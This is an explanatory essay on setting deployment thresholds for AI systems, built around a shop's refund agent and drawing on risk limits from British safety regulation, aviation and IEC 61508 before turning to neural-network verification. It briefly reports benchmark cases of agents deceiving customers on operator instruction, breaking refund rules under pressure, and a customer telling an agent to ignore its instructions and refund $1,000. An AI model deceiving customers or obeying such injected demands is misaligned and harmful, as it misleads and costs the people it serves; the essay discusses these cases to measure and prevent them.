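# When an AI System Is Safe Enough to Deploy: Formal Verification, Runtime Monitoring and Who Sets the Threshold

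## What has to be decided before an AI system is deployed

Deploying an AI system means using it on real people, money or machinery. Before that happens, someone has to set the deployment threshold, which consists of the level of risk people are willing to tolerate and the evidence required to show that the system stays within it.

A small case shows most of the difficulties. An online shop wants an AI agent to take over the work of its refund clerks, who read requests, look up orders and send money back. An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a model trained on a large amount of text to produce text) chooses the steps of a task and carries them out by calling tools, in this case the order database, the refund policy and the payment system. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it takes judgement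 that fixed rules handle badly. That need for judgement also makes it hard to predict what the agent will do.

The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the shop that uses it. A regulator is a public authority that can set or enforce rules, such as Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA includes a refund agent among its worked examples. It says a business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm built the agent, so the shop cannot leave the decision to its supplier.

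### Hazard, risk and residual risk

The basic terms come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. With the refund agent, the obvious hazard is a payment the shop did not owe, but others are easier to overlook. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) contains six tasks from a shop's support desk, in which an agent can go wrong by promising a refund far above its limit, acting on the wrong one of two similar customer accounts, or falsely telling a customer that a request has gone to the finance department. In one task the operator's own instructions tell the agent to make that false statement, so the agent deceives the customer by obeying the shop, a harm the shop would miss if it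 counted only money paid out in error.

ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the shop, these are how many requests reach the agent, how often it orders a wrong payment, and whether anyone can still stop or recover the money. The shop can reduce risk through any of the three, by leaving unusual orders to its clerks, buying a better agent, or holding payments for a day. OpenAI suggests rating each tool's risk by factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and pausing for checks before the agent uses a high-risk tool.

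Residual risk is the risk left after all these measures. Tolerable risk is the rate and severity of harm that whoever has authority agrees to accept in return for the benefits. ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe system in this sense can still do harm, as long as its residual risk is no greater than the tolerable risk.

### What counts as an error, and where

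Before anyone can measure how often an agent errs, someone has to write down what counts as an error. A specification is an exact statement of the property that a proof, monitor or test checks. Some shop rules are easy to turn into specifications. For example, a shop may require that a refund go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) translates this rule into a condition that a program can check: the payment method in the refund call must match the one on the order or be a gift card. Language models that had the rule in their instructions, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, still broke it when a hostile customer pressed for the money to go elsewhere.

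Other rules are hard to express formally. *trajectory-judge* (2026) sets out eight rules for a retailer's refund agent. One is to refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised, which can be checked by comparing two numbers. But another is to tell the customer only what the agent's observations support, and checking that requires understanding the reply.

Some policies can be read in more than one way. Amazon accepts returns in "unused condition", which leaves open whether a coat worn once indoors qualifies. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 400 return scenarios built around clauses of this kind, and all four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of them. The researchers chose the scenarios for their ambiguity, so the figure does not describe ordinary returns. A more capable model would not necessarily help, since human annotators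 who saw only the policy and a sample of the tasks disagreed as much as the models did. The shop has to decide what it means by "unused" before it can measure an error rate on such requests.

A specification can also be exact and still cover too little. *CXBench* (2026) tested seven language models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance and four other regulated fields. Judged on outcome alone, 69% of the runs passed, but 14% passed when the agent also had to meet the benchmark's regulatory requirements on how to handle the request. The failure rate for the same runs is therefore 31% or 86%, depending on the specification, so a tolerable failure rate is a usable threshold only if the specification is named with it.

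A safety claim also needs a stated range of conditions, called its operational domain. For the shop, this might be customers who write in English about goods from its own site, under this year's refund policy. If the shop starts to sell another firm's goods, the old evidence no longer covers every request. ISO/IEC ask for reasonably foreseeable misuse to be considered along with intended use. Fraud is foreseeable where an agent can pay out money, so a domain limited to honest customers would leave out many of the requests that matter most. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. In one support-desk task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, a customer claims in a ticket comment that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund.

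The shop can set all this out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that wrong payments and wrong refusals stay below the tolerable rate within the domain. Narrower claims support it, and each needs its own evidence, such as a proof about the payment check or test results on refusals. Writing the argument out can expose a gap, such as a test that used last year's policy, but not a hazard that nobody has thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that safety cases may create a false sense of safety for this reason, and that they are less useful where risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. By that standard, the refund desk is a fairly favourable case, and much easier than a general-purpose model that anyone can use for anything.

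### Four meanings of "threshold"

If the shop's manager writes "threshold: 99%" on the approval form, the figure could mean the share of refunds the agent must get right, how confident the shop must be that the agent reaches the required share, or the score at which a monitor blocks a payment. The developer of the underlying model may also have published thresholds that have nothing to do with refunds.

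The tolerable rate of harm is a limit on what happens to people and their money. It sets how many wrong payments above a certain size, and how many wrong refusals, are acceptable for a given number of requests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold and defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation and nuclear regulators already state such limits as numbers.

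A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which its developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. Developers of the most advanced models set these thresholds for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, partly because ability is easier to measure than risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe the thresholds as a proxy for risk that often neglects the circumstances of use. The shop would be wrong to trust a model with refunds just because it is below all of its developer's capability thresholds, since a model too weak to help with a cyberattack may also be too weak to tell two customer accounts apart. It would also be wrong to reject a model for crossing a threshold for hacking if the developer's safeguards deal with that ability and the model makes fewer mistakes with refunds than weaker models do. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies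 use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then, for now, rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk from AI are still so unreliable.

The standard of evidence sets how sure the shop must be that harm stays below the tolerable rate. Suppose the agent handles a few dozen trial requests without a mistake. Its observed error rate is zero, which is below any limit the shop could set, but an agent whose true error rate is too high could easily pass so short a trial. If the shop only compares the observed rate with the tolerable rate, it will approve some agents because they were lucky. A strict standard of evidence also doesn't make up for a lax limit on harm, because an agent that almost certainly stays within a lax limit may still do a great deal of damage.

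An alarm threshold is a setting on a monitor. For example, a monitor might give each proposed refund a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and block those above 0.9. The 0.9 is not a limit on harm, and it can be read as a probability only if someone has checked that the scores behave like probabilities. Lowering the threshold blocks more bad refunds but also more good ones, so the miss rate (the share of unsafe events that the monitor lets through) falls and the false alarm rate (the share of safe events that it flags) rises. The rate of bad refunds that get through is the rate at which the agent proposes them, multiplied by the miss rate. Harm can therefore go from tolerable one month to intolerable the next under the same threshold, if fraudsters start targeting the shop and the agent proposes more bad refunds.

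This last confusion is probably the easiest to fall into without noticing. If clerks who are tired of false alarms raise the alarm threshold to shorten their queue, more bad refunds get through, and the shop runs a higher risk that nobody with authority over it agreed to.

### Proof, testing and monitoring

Formal verification, which is done before deployment, is a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a specification for every input in a stated set. A test examines a sample of runs, whereas a proof works from code or equations and can show that something never happens, given certain assumptions. The shop's engineers might prove that the small program in front of the payment system releases money only to the order's own payment method or a gift card. The proof would hold whatever a customer wrote, provided that the order database is correct and the verifier is sound,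 meaning that it never declares a false property true. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others in the field, reports that formal verification scales badly to large systems and often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning. Whether a coat is unused is one such property.

Statistical testing examines what the whole agent does, including its language model, on a sample of cases. It also starts before deployment and can continue in the field. It gives an upper bound on how often the agent fails, with a stated level of confidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a set of tests called τ-bench, in which a simulated customer with an identity, a history and a goal talks to an agent that can modify orders and process refunds but must follow policy rules. Researchers can count how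 often the agent breaks a rule or gives wrong information. The count applies to real use only if real customers resemble the simulated ones, and a rare enough failure may never appear in the sample.

A runtime monitor observes the system while it is in use and warns, blocks or hands over when it detects a problem. It examines individual events, so it can report only that it caught a problem this time. In the design of *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the monitor checks each proposed call before the tool executes. It can also keep a duty open, such as confirming a refund to the customer, until the agent has done it. Checking before execution matters because suppressing the result of a call does not undo what the tool has already done. A monitor that only reads the payment log detects a bad refund after the money has left. When the monitor blocks a refund,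 the shop needs a fallback, which is a safe action or simpler controller that takes over. Here, the fallback is a clerk. *Science of Safe AI* identifies the lack of ground truth as the main limit on monitoring. For example, the monitor cannot independently check during the conversation whether the customer wore the coat. For the same reason, even a long record of catches cannot establish the miss rate unless someone also looks for problems the monitor missed.

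### Estimating a risk and accepting it

ISO/IEC separate risk analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates the risk, from risk evaluation, which determines whether that risk is tolerable. Engineers and statisticians can do the analysis, and further data can prove them wrong. But they cannot use data to determine how many customers may wrongly be denied a refund so that the shop can save on wages. Whoever sets that number accepts a harm in exchange for a benefit, and needs authority as well as knowledge to do so.

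The refund agent shows why it matters who sets the threshold. The shop loses money on mistaken payments and can choose to accept that loss, as it does with shoplifting. Mistaken refusals harm customers, who have not agreed to the risk and have legal rights when goods are faulty. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society", not to the supplier's convenience. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, a public regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas the developers of advanced AI models mostly apply their own thresholds.

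The order of the decisions matters too. Ziosi and colleagues, following established standards, put the criteria for accepting risk in the planning stage, before anyone has analysed a risk. Otherwise a shop that has already paid for its agent will be tempted to find whatever rate the tests show acceptable. Koessler and colleagues count protection against this kind of motivated reasoning among the arguments for risk thresholds. For the refund agent, a sensible order would be:

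1. The shop describes the operational domain and the hazards. Whoever has the authority then fixes the tolerable risk and the standard of evidence.
2. Engineers write the specifications, and work out what proof, testing and monitoring can each establish about them.
3. They combine that evidence, together with the safeguards around the agent, into an estimate of the residual risk.
4. The shop compares the estimate with the tolerable risk. It may then deploy the agent, narrow the domain, add safeguards and estimate again, or keep its clerks.
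5. Once the agent is in use, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews its exchanges with customers, as the CMA advises, and the shop returns to the earlier steps when the agent, the policy or the customers change.

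## How much risk is acceptable, and whether any level can be

The refund shop has no official figure to use. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, reports that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. Developers offer little guidance either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state how much risk of such harm the company would accept. Regulators in other industries set their limits decades ago, and whoever sets one for an AI system will probably borrow from them.

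### Britain's bands, and the duty to go lower

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work in Britain. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts those risks into three bands and sets numerical boundaries for risks of death. A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for workers in all but exceptional cases, whatever the benefits. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to a danger for the sake of society as a whole. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. For comparison, a person's risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year. In June 2025 HSE said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

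A company whose activity falls in the tolerable band between those limits must still reduce the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. Suppose a safeguard costs £150,000 a year and prevents harm worth £100,000. Under the British duty, the company must install it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The threshold for "grossly" is uncertain, and HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance on the duty. HSE also expects companies to follow established good practice as a minimum, even if their own estimates put the risk very low.

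In practice this duty matters more than the upper limits, which HSE says "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the 1 in 1,000 limit for workers. A developer who treated that limit as a target would be accepting far more risk than workers faced even in hazardous industries.

Averages can also hide who is at risk. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, which is within the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants. An AI system with a low average error rate could likewise concentrate its errors on one group of customers.

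### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation limits the failure of equipment, whereas HSE's bands limit the risk to a person. British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s for Concorde, as FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recounts. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That gave a total of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Checking every system against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

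10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The limit of one in a billion is therefore the accident rate of the time, reduced to the share that systems caused and divided by 100. JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, the older European version of the guidance, says the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". Nobody derived the limit from the value of a life or asked passengers what risk they would accept. The FAA keeps it because the safety achieved in service has remained acceptable.

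The limit also comes with conditions that people often omit when quoting it. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. Meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and the FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals. A language model that can both approve and carry out an irreversible action would break the single-failure rule, whatever its measured error rate.

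Regulators of the same technology can also set different risk limits. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators must keep the risk of reactor failure below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the French limit is ten times stricter.

### How severity sets the evidence

The FAA's one-in-a-billion limit applies only to the worst failures. For each step down in severity, the agency allows a failure rate a hundred times higher and asks for less evidence.

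| Effect of the failure | Highest average rate per flight hour | Evidence expected |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | A review of the design and installation, with no calculation |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Engineering judgement and the record of similar systems may be enough |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | A very thorough assessment, usually with a calculation |
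| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | The same, plus proof against single failures |

More severe failures call for better evidence, because a mistaken approval does more damage and the permitted failure rate soon becomes too low for ordinary trials to confirm. The lower the limit, the more tests are needed. The FAA accepts that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, and it lets manufacturers rely partly on disciplined development. Engineers check that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

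IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, applies the same idea through four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each SIL sets how reliably a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, must work. The software company itemis gives separate figures for functions that act rarely and those that act often or all the time.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
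|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The level follows from the tolerable risk. Engineers compare the risk without protection with the tolerable risk, and the protective function must close the gap, according to the University of Edinburgh's lecture *ISO 61508 Development* (2024). Suppose a tank would burst once in ten years without a shutdown system, and its owners may tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The shutdown system must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which requires SIL 3.

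The failure figures for a SIL cover random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, but not software faults. A mistake in the software or the specification is present from the start and recurs whenever the same conditions do, so itemis says that a failure probability for such faults is not meaningful. The standard instead sets development process requirements for each level. The JAA made the same exception for aircraft software, because nobody can tell how many errors remain after testing.

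Most of what can go wrong with a language model is of this second kind, which makes it hard to say what "SIL 3" would mean for one. The next edition of IEC 61508 will cover only some AI software. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body's notice of the draft, sorts AI software into three technology classes. The draft applies to class I, and to class II with additional requirements. For class III, it provides SILs only for the hardware that runs the software. Voting on the draft closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected publication date.

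### Dividing a risk budget

Aviation's hundred equal shares form a risk budget, a total rate of harm that engineers divide among the ways a system can fail. If the refund shop tolerates 100 wrong payments per million requests, it might allow 40 for fraud, 30 for wrong amounts and 10 for payments to the wrong account, and reserve 20 for failures that nobody has listed yet. The shares need not be equal. A failure that does more damage, or is easy to prevent, should get a smaller share.

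*Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, from a Schneider Electric manual, describes how engineers check a risk budget by adding the failure rates along the whole chain of a safety function and comparing the total with the limit for its safety integrity level (SIL). The sum doesn't underestimate the risk even when failures are linked, because the chance that at least one of several failures occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

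Multiplying failure rates is less safe, because the result holds only if the failures are independent. In one of the FAA's examples, a part fails once in a million flight hours and its backup is out of action one time in 1,000, so both should fail together once in a billion flight hours. The FAA therefore also asks for a search for common causes, such as a fire or an error in a shared specification. If the shop uses a second copy of the same model to check its agent's payments, a message that deceives one copy will probably deceive the other, and multiplying their failure rates will give a figure that is far too low.

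A budget also depends on a complete list of failures. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions instead of 100, each could meet the one-in-a-billion limit and the total risk could still be ten times what the British regulators intended. Engineers can list an aircraft's parts and ask what happens when each one fails, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model, so any share of the budget set aside for unknown failures is partly a guess.

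### Comparing with a human, and weighing harm against benefit

For a task that people already do, it seems natural to require the AI system to be no worse than a competent human. If the shop's clerks wrongly refuse 1 request in 200, the agent may wrongly refuse at most 1 in 200. Customers already live with that rate, so the shop would not be asking them to accept anything new.

This comparison requires knowing the clerks' error rate, though, and few employers measure it. Even in aviation, the FAA does not consider it feasible at present to assign probabilities to errors by crews and mechanics. The shop must also decide whether "competent" means its average clerk, its best one, or a clerk at the end of a long shift. Even if the agent and the clerks have the same average error rate, their errors can follow different patterns. If one clerk out of 20 misreads a new policy, about a twentieth of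 the requests it covers will be handled wrongly, whereas an agent that misreads it will get every such request wrong until someone notices.

Some uses have no sensible human baseline. An ability that was harmless in one expert may be dangerous when a model gives it to millions of strangers. *Bounding the Black Box* adds that people have relied on instinct in emergency response and urgent medical triage, so society has no agreed failure rate for them and no accident record from which to derive one. Developers of advanced models often use a looser comparison called marginal risk, the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues criticise them for choosing inconsistent baselines. If the baseline is last year's model, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the one before and still pass.

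Another approach is to weigh the harm directly against the benefit. Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk this way in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. This allows more risk where the benefit is greater, which fits AI well, since the same error rate might be worth accepting in a clinic with no doctor but not in one with several. HSE objects that weighing alone sets no upper limit on risk, so small gains to enough people can justify almost any danger to a few.

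HSE therefore combines the approaches by fixing a limit on the risk to each individual and weighing costs against benefits only below that limit. This seems the best model for AI. A company could not trade away the safety of a minority, and because it would still have a duty to keep reducing risk, it could not treat the limit as a target. A human baseline is still useful as evidence of what is practicable, and an AI system that does worse than the people it replaces should need a very strong justification.

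### Failures per use, per hour and per person

Suppose an AI system fails once in a million uses. At a billion uses a day, that is 1,000 failures a day. The Open University stresses in its teaching on risk that one-in-a-million figures are usually upper bounds, so the real number may be lower. But a regulator who adopts the figure as a limit has agreed to up to 1,000 failures a day. Few people would object to that limit if each failure were a garbled restaurant booking, but it would be absurd if each were a lethal dose of medicine.

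The risk to one person depends on how often that person uses the system. If 100 million people account for the billion daily uses, at ten each, then each person makes 3,650 uses a year and has about a 1 in 270 chance of meeting a failure. If the failures were fatal, that would be nearly four times HSE's limit for workers. To keep each user's risk at one in a million a year, the system could fail only once in 3.65 billion uses, and about 100 users would still die every year. *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria*, by the consultancy Primatech, distinguishes group risk, which depends on how many people are present, from individual risk, which does not. Individual risk includes all the hazards that could affect a person, so a hundred AI systems that each met the one-in-a-million standard could together bring someone's risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, HSE's limit for the public.

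Aviation often measures risk per hour of flight. The International Federation of Airworthiness argues that time of exposure relates best to people's lives, although accident statistics are also reported per flight and per departure. At one system-caused accident per ten million hours, a passenger who flies ten hours a year runs an annual risk of one in a million, and a pilot who flies 800 hours a year runs a risk of about 1 in 12,500. Hours are a less consistent measure of exposure for an AI agent, because it may take five actions in an hour or five thousand. If an agent fails once in a million actions and a task takes 1,000 actions, about one task in 1,000 will contain a failure.

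It also matters whether failures happen separately or all at once. HSE has a separate limit for major industrial sites, where an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a group of industrial installations to be just tolerable after improvements. A faulty update to a widely used AI model could cause 1,000 failures on the same morning that would otherwise have been scattered, leaving hospitals or banks unable to cope. A limit for such a system should therefore state the yearly risk to each person, the total harm to everyone, and how many people a single failure may affect.

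### The case that no assurance is enough

All of these methods assume that some level of risk is tolerable. The opposing view is that some AI systems should not be used, no matter how good the evidence that they are safe. British policy allows for that view, since the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts that society rejects some risks because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely.

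The argument is strongest for irreversible catastrophes. After an air crash, investigators find the cause and manufacturers fix it, and decades of such corrections are a large part of why aviation's safety figures can be trusted. A disaster that ended or permanently crippled human society would leave no one to make the correction. Behrens and Özcan list the potential for irreversible, large-scale and poorly predictable harm among the defining characteristics of advanced AI.

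The existing scales don't extend that far. The FAA's top category starts at two deaths and has the same limit for a full airliner. HSE's criterion of 50 deaths in 5,000 years is 0.01 deaths a year. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed all eight billion people alive could happen no more than once in 800 billion years. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different kinds of risk. It doesn't suit this one, because no one could gather evidence that a system met such a limit, and the calculation leaves out future generations.

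The calculation behind a very small probability may also be wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. The FAA has a milder version of this concern and generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable.

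Some people conclude that society should draw red lines instead of setting probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this approach to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, and cites the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for clear and verifiable limits on universally unacceptable risks. A rule against any chance of catastrophe would forbid too much, since almost every choice carries some chance, including the choice to refuse a system that might have helped to stop a pandemic. A prohibition is more workable if it names something people can check. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, because it was so hard to control. Safer alternatives were available, which made the ban easier to justify. By that reasoning, the case for banning an AI system is strong if the system could contribute to irreversible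 harm, people have no safeguard they trust, and they can get most of the benefit in another way.

A different objection is that nobody can calculate many of the risks from AI. According to the OECD's account of an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit, participants doubted that aviation-style limits would work for the most advanced models, because these are new, change constantly, can be used for almost anything and have few past incidents to learn from. Nobody can know that a risk is below a limit without being able to estimate it. Other participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

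Regulators approve some things whose risk they cannot calculate. The FAA exempts evacuation equipment from its probability rules because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out the odds, and instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* presents the British bands as applicable whether or not a risk can be quantified. But engineers can judge the danger of an escape slide without a number because they understand how it works and what happens when it fails. Similarly, if the shop's payment system stops the agent from paying out more than £10,000 a day, the shop knows the most it can lose in a day, even if it doesn't know how often the agent will err. The harm from a general-purpose model with internet access usually has no such limit. If nobody can bound either the frequency or the size of the harm,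 there is no basis for approving the system, and it should be refused until someone can.

The remaining objection is that some people never agreed to the risk. A construction worker accepts risk in return for a wage, but a pedestrian hit by a driverless car may have had no say in its use and no benefit from it. On a strict view, imposing any risk on people without their consent wrongs them, however small the risk, so better evidence of safety does not answer the objection.

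Taken literally, the strict view would also rule out gas mains and most road traffic, because no one can get the agreement of everybody nearby. HSE concedes that a tolerable risk will not be acceptable to everyone and relies on public decisions instead, which leaves open who has the right to set the tolerable level. The objection still supports a fixed limit on the risk to each individual, and stricter rules for those least able to protect themselves, such as Britain's ban on employing under-18s in lead smelting. It also supports giving people a choice where possible, for example by letting any customer in the shop ask for a clerk.

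### The cost of refusing, and permission with limits

Refusing a system can harm people too, although they are harder to identify. HSE points out that electricity kills people every year and saves many more by heating homes and powering life-support machines. Suppose a hospital's staff miss 12 emergencies in every 10,000 patients and an AI triage system would miss 8. Refusing the system then leads to four more missed emergencies per 10,000 patients, and those patients did not consent to the refusal either.

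The harm done by refusing permission depends on what people already have. When developers want to build houses near a chemical plant, HSE in most cases advises against a significant development if the yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its general limit for the public. It can be this strict because turning down new houses costs much less than altering ones where people already live. Most AI systems awaiting approval are like the unbuilt houses, since the clerks or doctors are still there to do the work. That is a reason to set a stricter standard before deployment than later, when the old staff have gone and customers depend on the system.

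A mistaken delay is also easier to correct than a catastrophe, because society can end the delay once the evidence improves but cannot undo an extinction. This favours waiting where a catastrophe is a credible possibility, even though the deaths of patients in the meantime are irreversible too.

Those in charge can usually choose something between full deployment and none. Nuclear regulators grant, extend and withdraw licences, and French operators must pass periodic safety reviews to keep theirs. The developer of the system with a billion daily uses could start with 1% of them, and expand only if the system's record stayed good. At one failure in a million uses, the first stage would produce ten failures a day instead of 1,000. Because the first stage can cause less harm than the last, it can be approved on weaker evidence.

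Starting small helps only if the harm would appear before the system is deployed more widely. A trial with a few thousand customers may attract no serious fraudsters, and a three-month trial will not reveal a harm that takes years to appear. Withdrawing permission also has limits. HSE notes that a ban does not fully solve the problem once a hazard has spread, and gives the example of asbestos, which crews still have to remove before they demolish old buildings. An AI model is similarly hard to withdraw once its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the developer can take down the file but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The evidence for publishing therefore has to cover everything that people might later do with the model.

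## What formal verification can prove about an AI system

Once someone has set the tolerable risk, a proof is the strongest evidence that a system stays within it. Engineers can prove a lot about a small network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, but less about a large image classifier and very little about the language model inside the refund agent.

### Proving a property of a small network

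A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the values it receives and passes every sum through a simple function, often relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights are the main part of the network's parameters, and each unit that computes a sum and applies the function is a neuron. A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property of the output. It tries to prove that the property holds for every allowed input or to find a counterexample, an allowed input for which the property fails.

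This network is small enough to verify by hand:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose the property is that y is at most 1.5. This is true because y is x without any minus sign, so it never exceeds 1. But a program cannot prove it by testing every value of x, because there are infinitely many.

The method that takes the least computation, interval bounds, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, relu(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does relu(−x). Their sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method can't prove the property. It doesn't disprove it either, because no x gives y = 2. The upper bound is too high because the method treats the two terms separately, even though relu(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1 and relu(−x) only at x = −1.

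A linear relaxation keeps track of x. It replaces each relu with a straight line that is never below it. Between −1 and 1, the line (x + 1)/2 does this for relu(x), and (1 − x)/2 does it for relu(−x). Adding them gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, leaving a bound of 1, which proves the property. For lower bounds, the verifier can use any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, since all such lines stay on or below relu. Using relu(x) ≥ x and relu(−x) ≥ 0 gives only y ≥ −1, whereas a slope of 0 for both gives y ≥ 0. Good verifiers adjust the slopes automatically to tighten the final bound.

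The verifier can also split the problem into cases at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, then relu(−x) is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then relu(x) is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Even the simple interval bounds are enough within each case.

Branch and bound combines these ideas. The verifier calculates a bound for the whole input set. If that bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier splits the set by dividing the range of an input or treating "this neuron is on" and "this neuron is off" as separate cases. It then bounds each part, discards the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest, until nothing is left or it finds a counterexample. With 300 undecided neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, far too many to check one by one, so the verifier needs tight bounds that settle huge numbers of them at once.

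Engineers can also give the whole problem to an exact solver. They describe each neuron with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For r = relu(x) in the example, the conditions are r ≥ 0, r ≥ x, r ≤ a and r ≤ x + 1 − a. Setting a = 1 forces r = x, and setting a = 0 forces r = 0. A general optimisation program can then find the largest possible y, which is exactly 1. This method is complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time. Linear bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes fail to give an answer.

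### Why no verifier is fast on every network

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that show why verification is hard in general. Each problem starts from a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", that must all hold. The network takes one input between 0 and 1 for each variable.

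The network can use one neuron for each clause. For the clause above, relu(c − a − b) is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Two more neurons per variable compute relu(x) − relu(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so fractional values are ruled out. An input that makes all of these terms zero is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and nobody has found a method that does. A counterexample is quick to check because it takes only one run of the network. Together these facts make verification NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

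NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though. Four of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. The only way to find out how verifiers perform on networks that people might use is to run them on those networks.

### What the tools can verify now

Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew, and there were 16 main and 9 additional benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 24 main and 6 additional benchmarks, with 3,618 problems in total. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often a minute or two.

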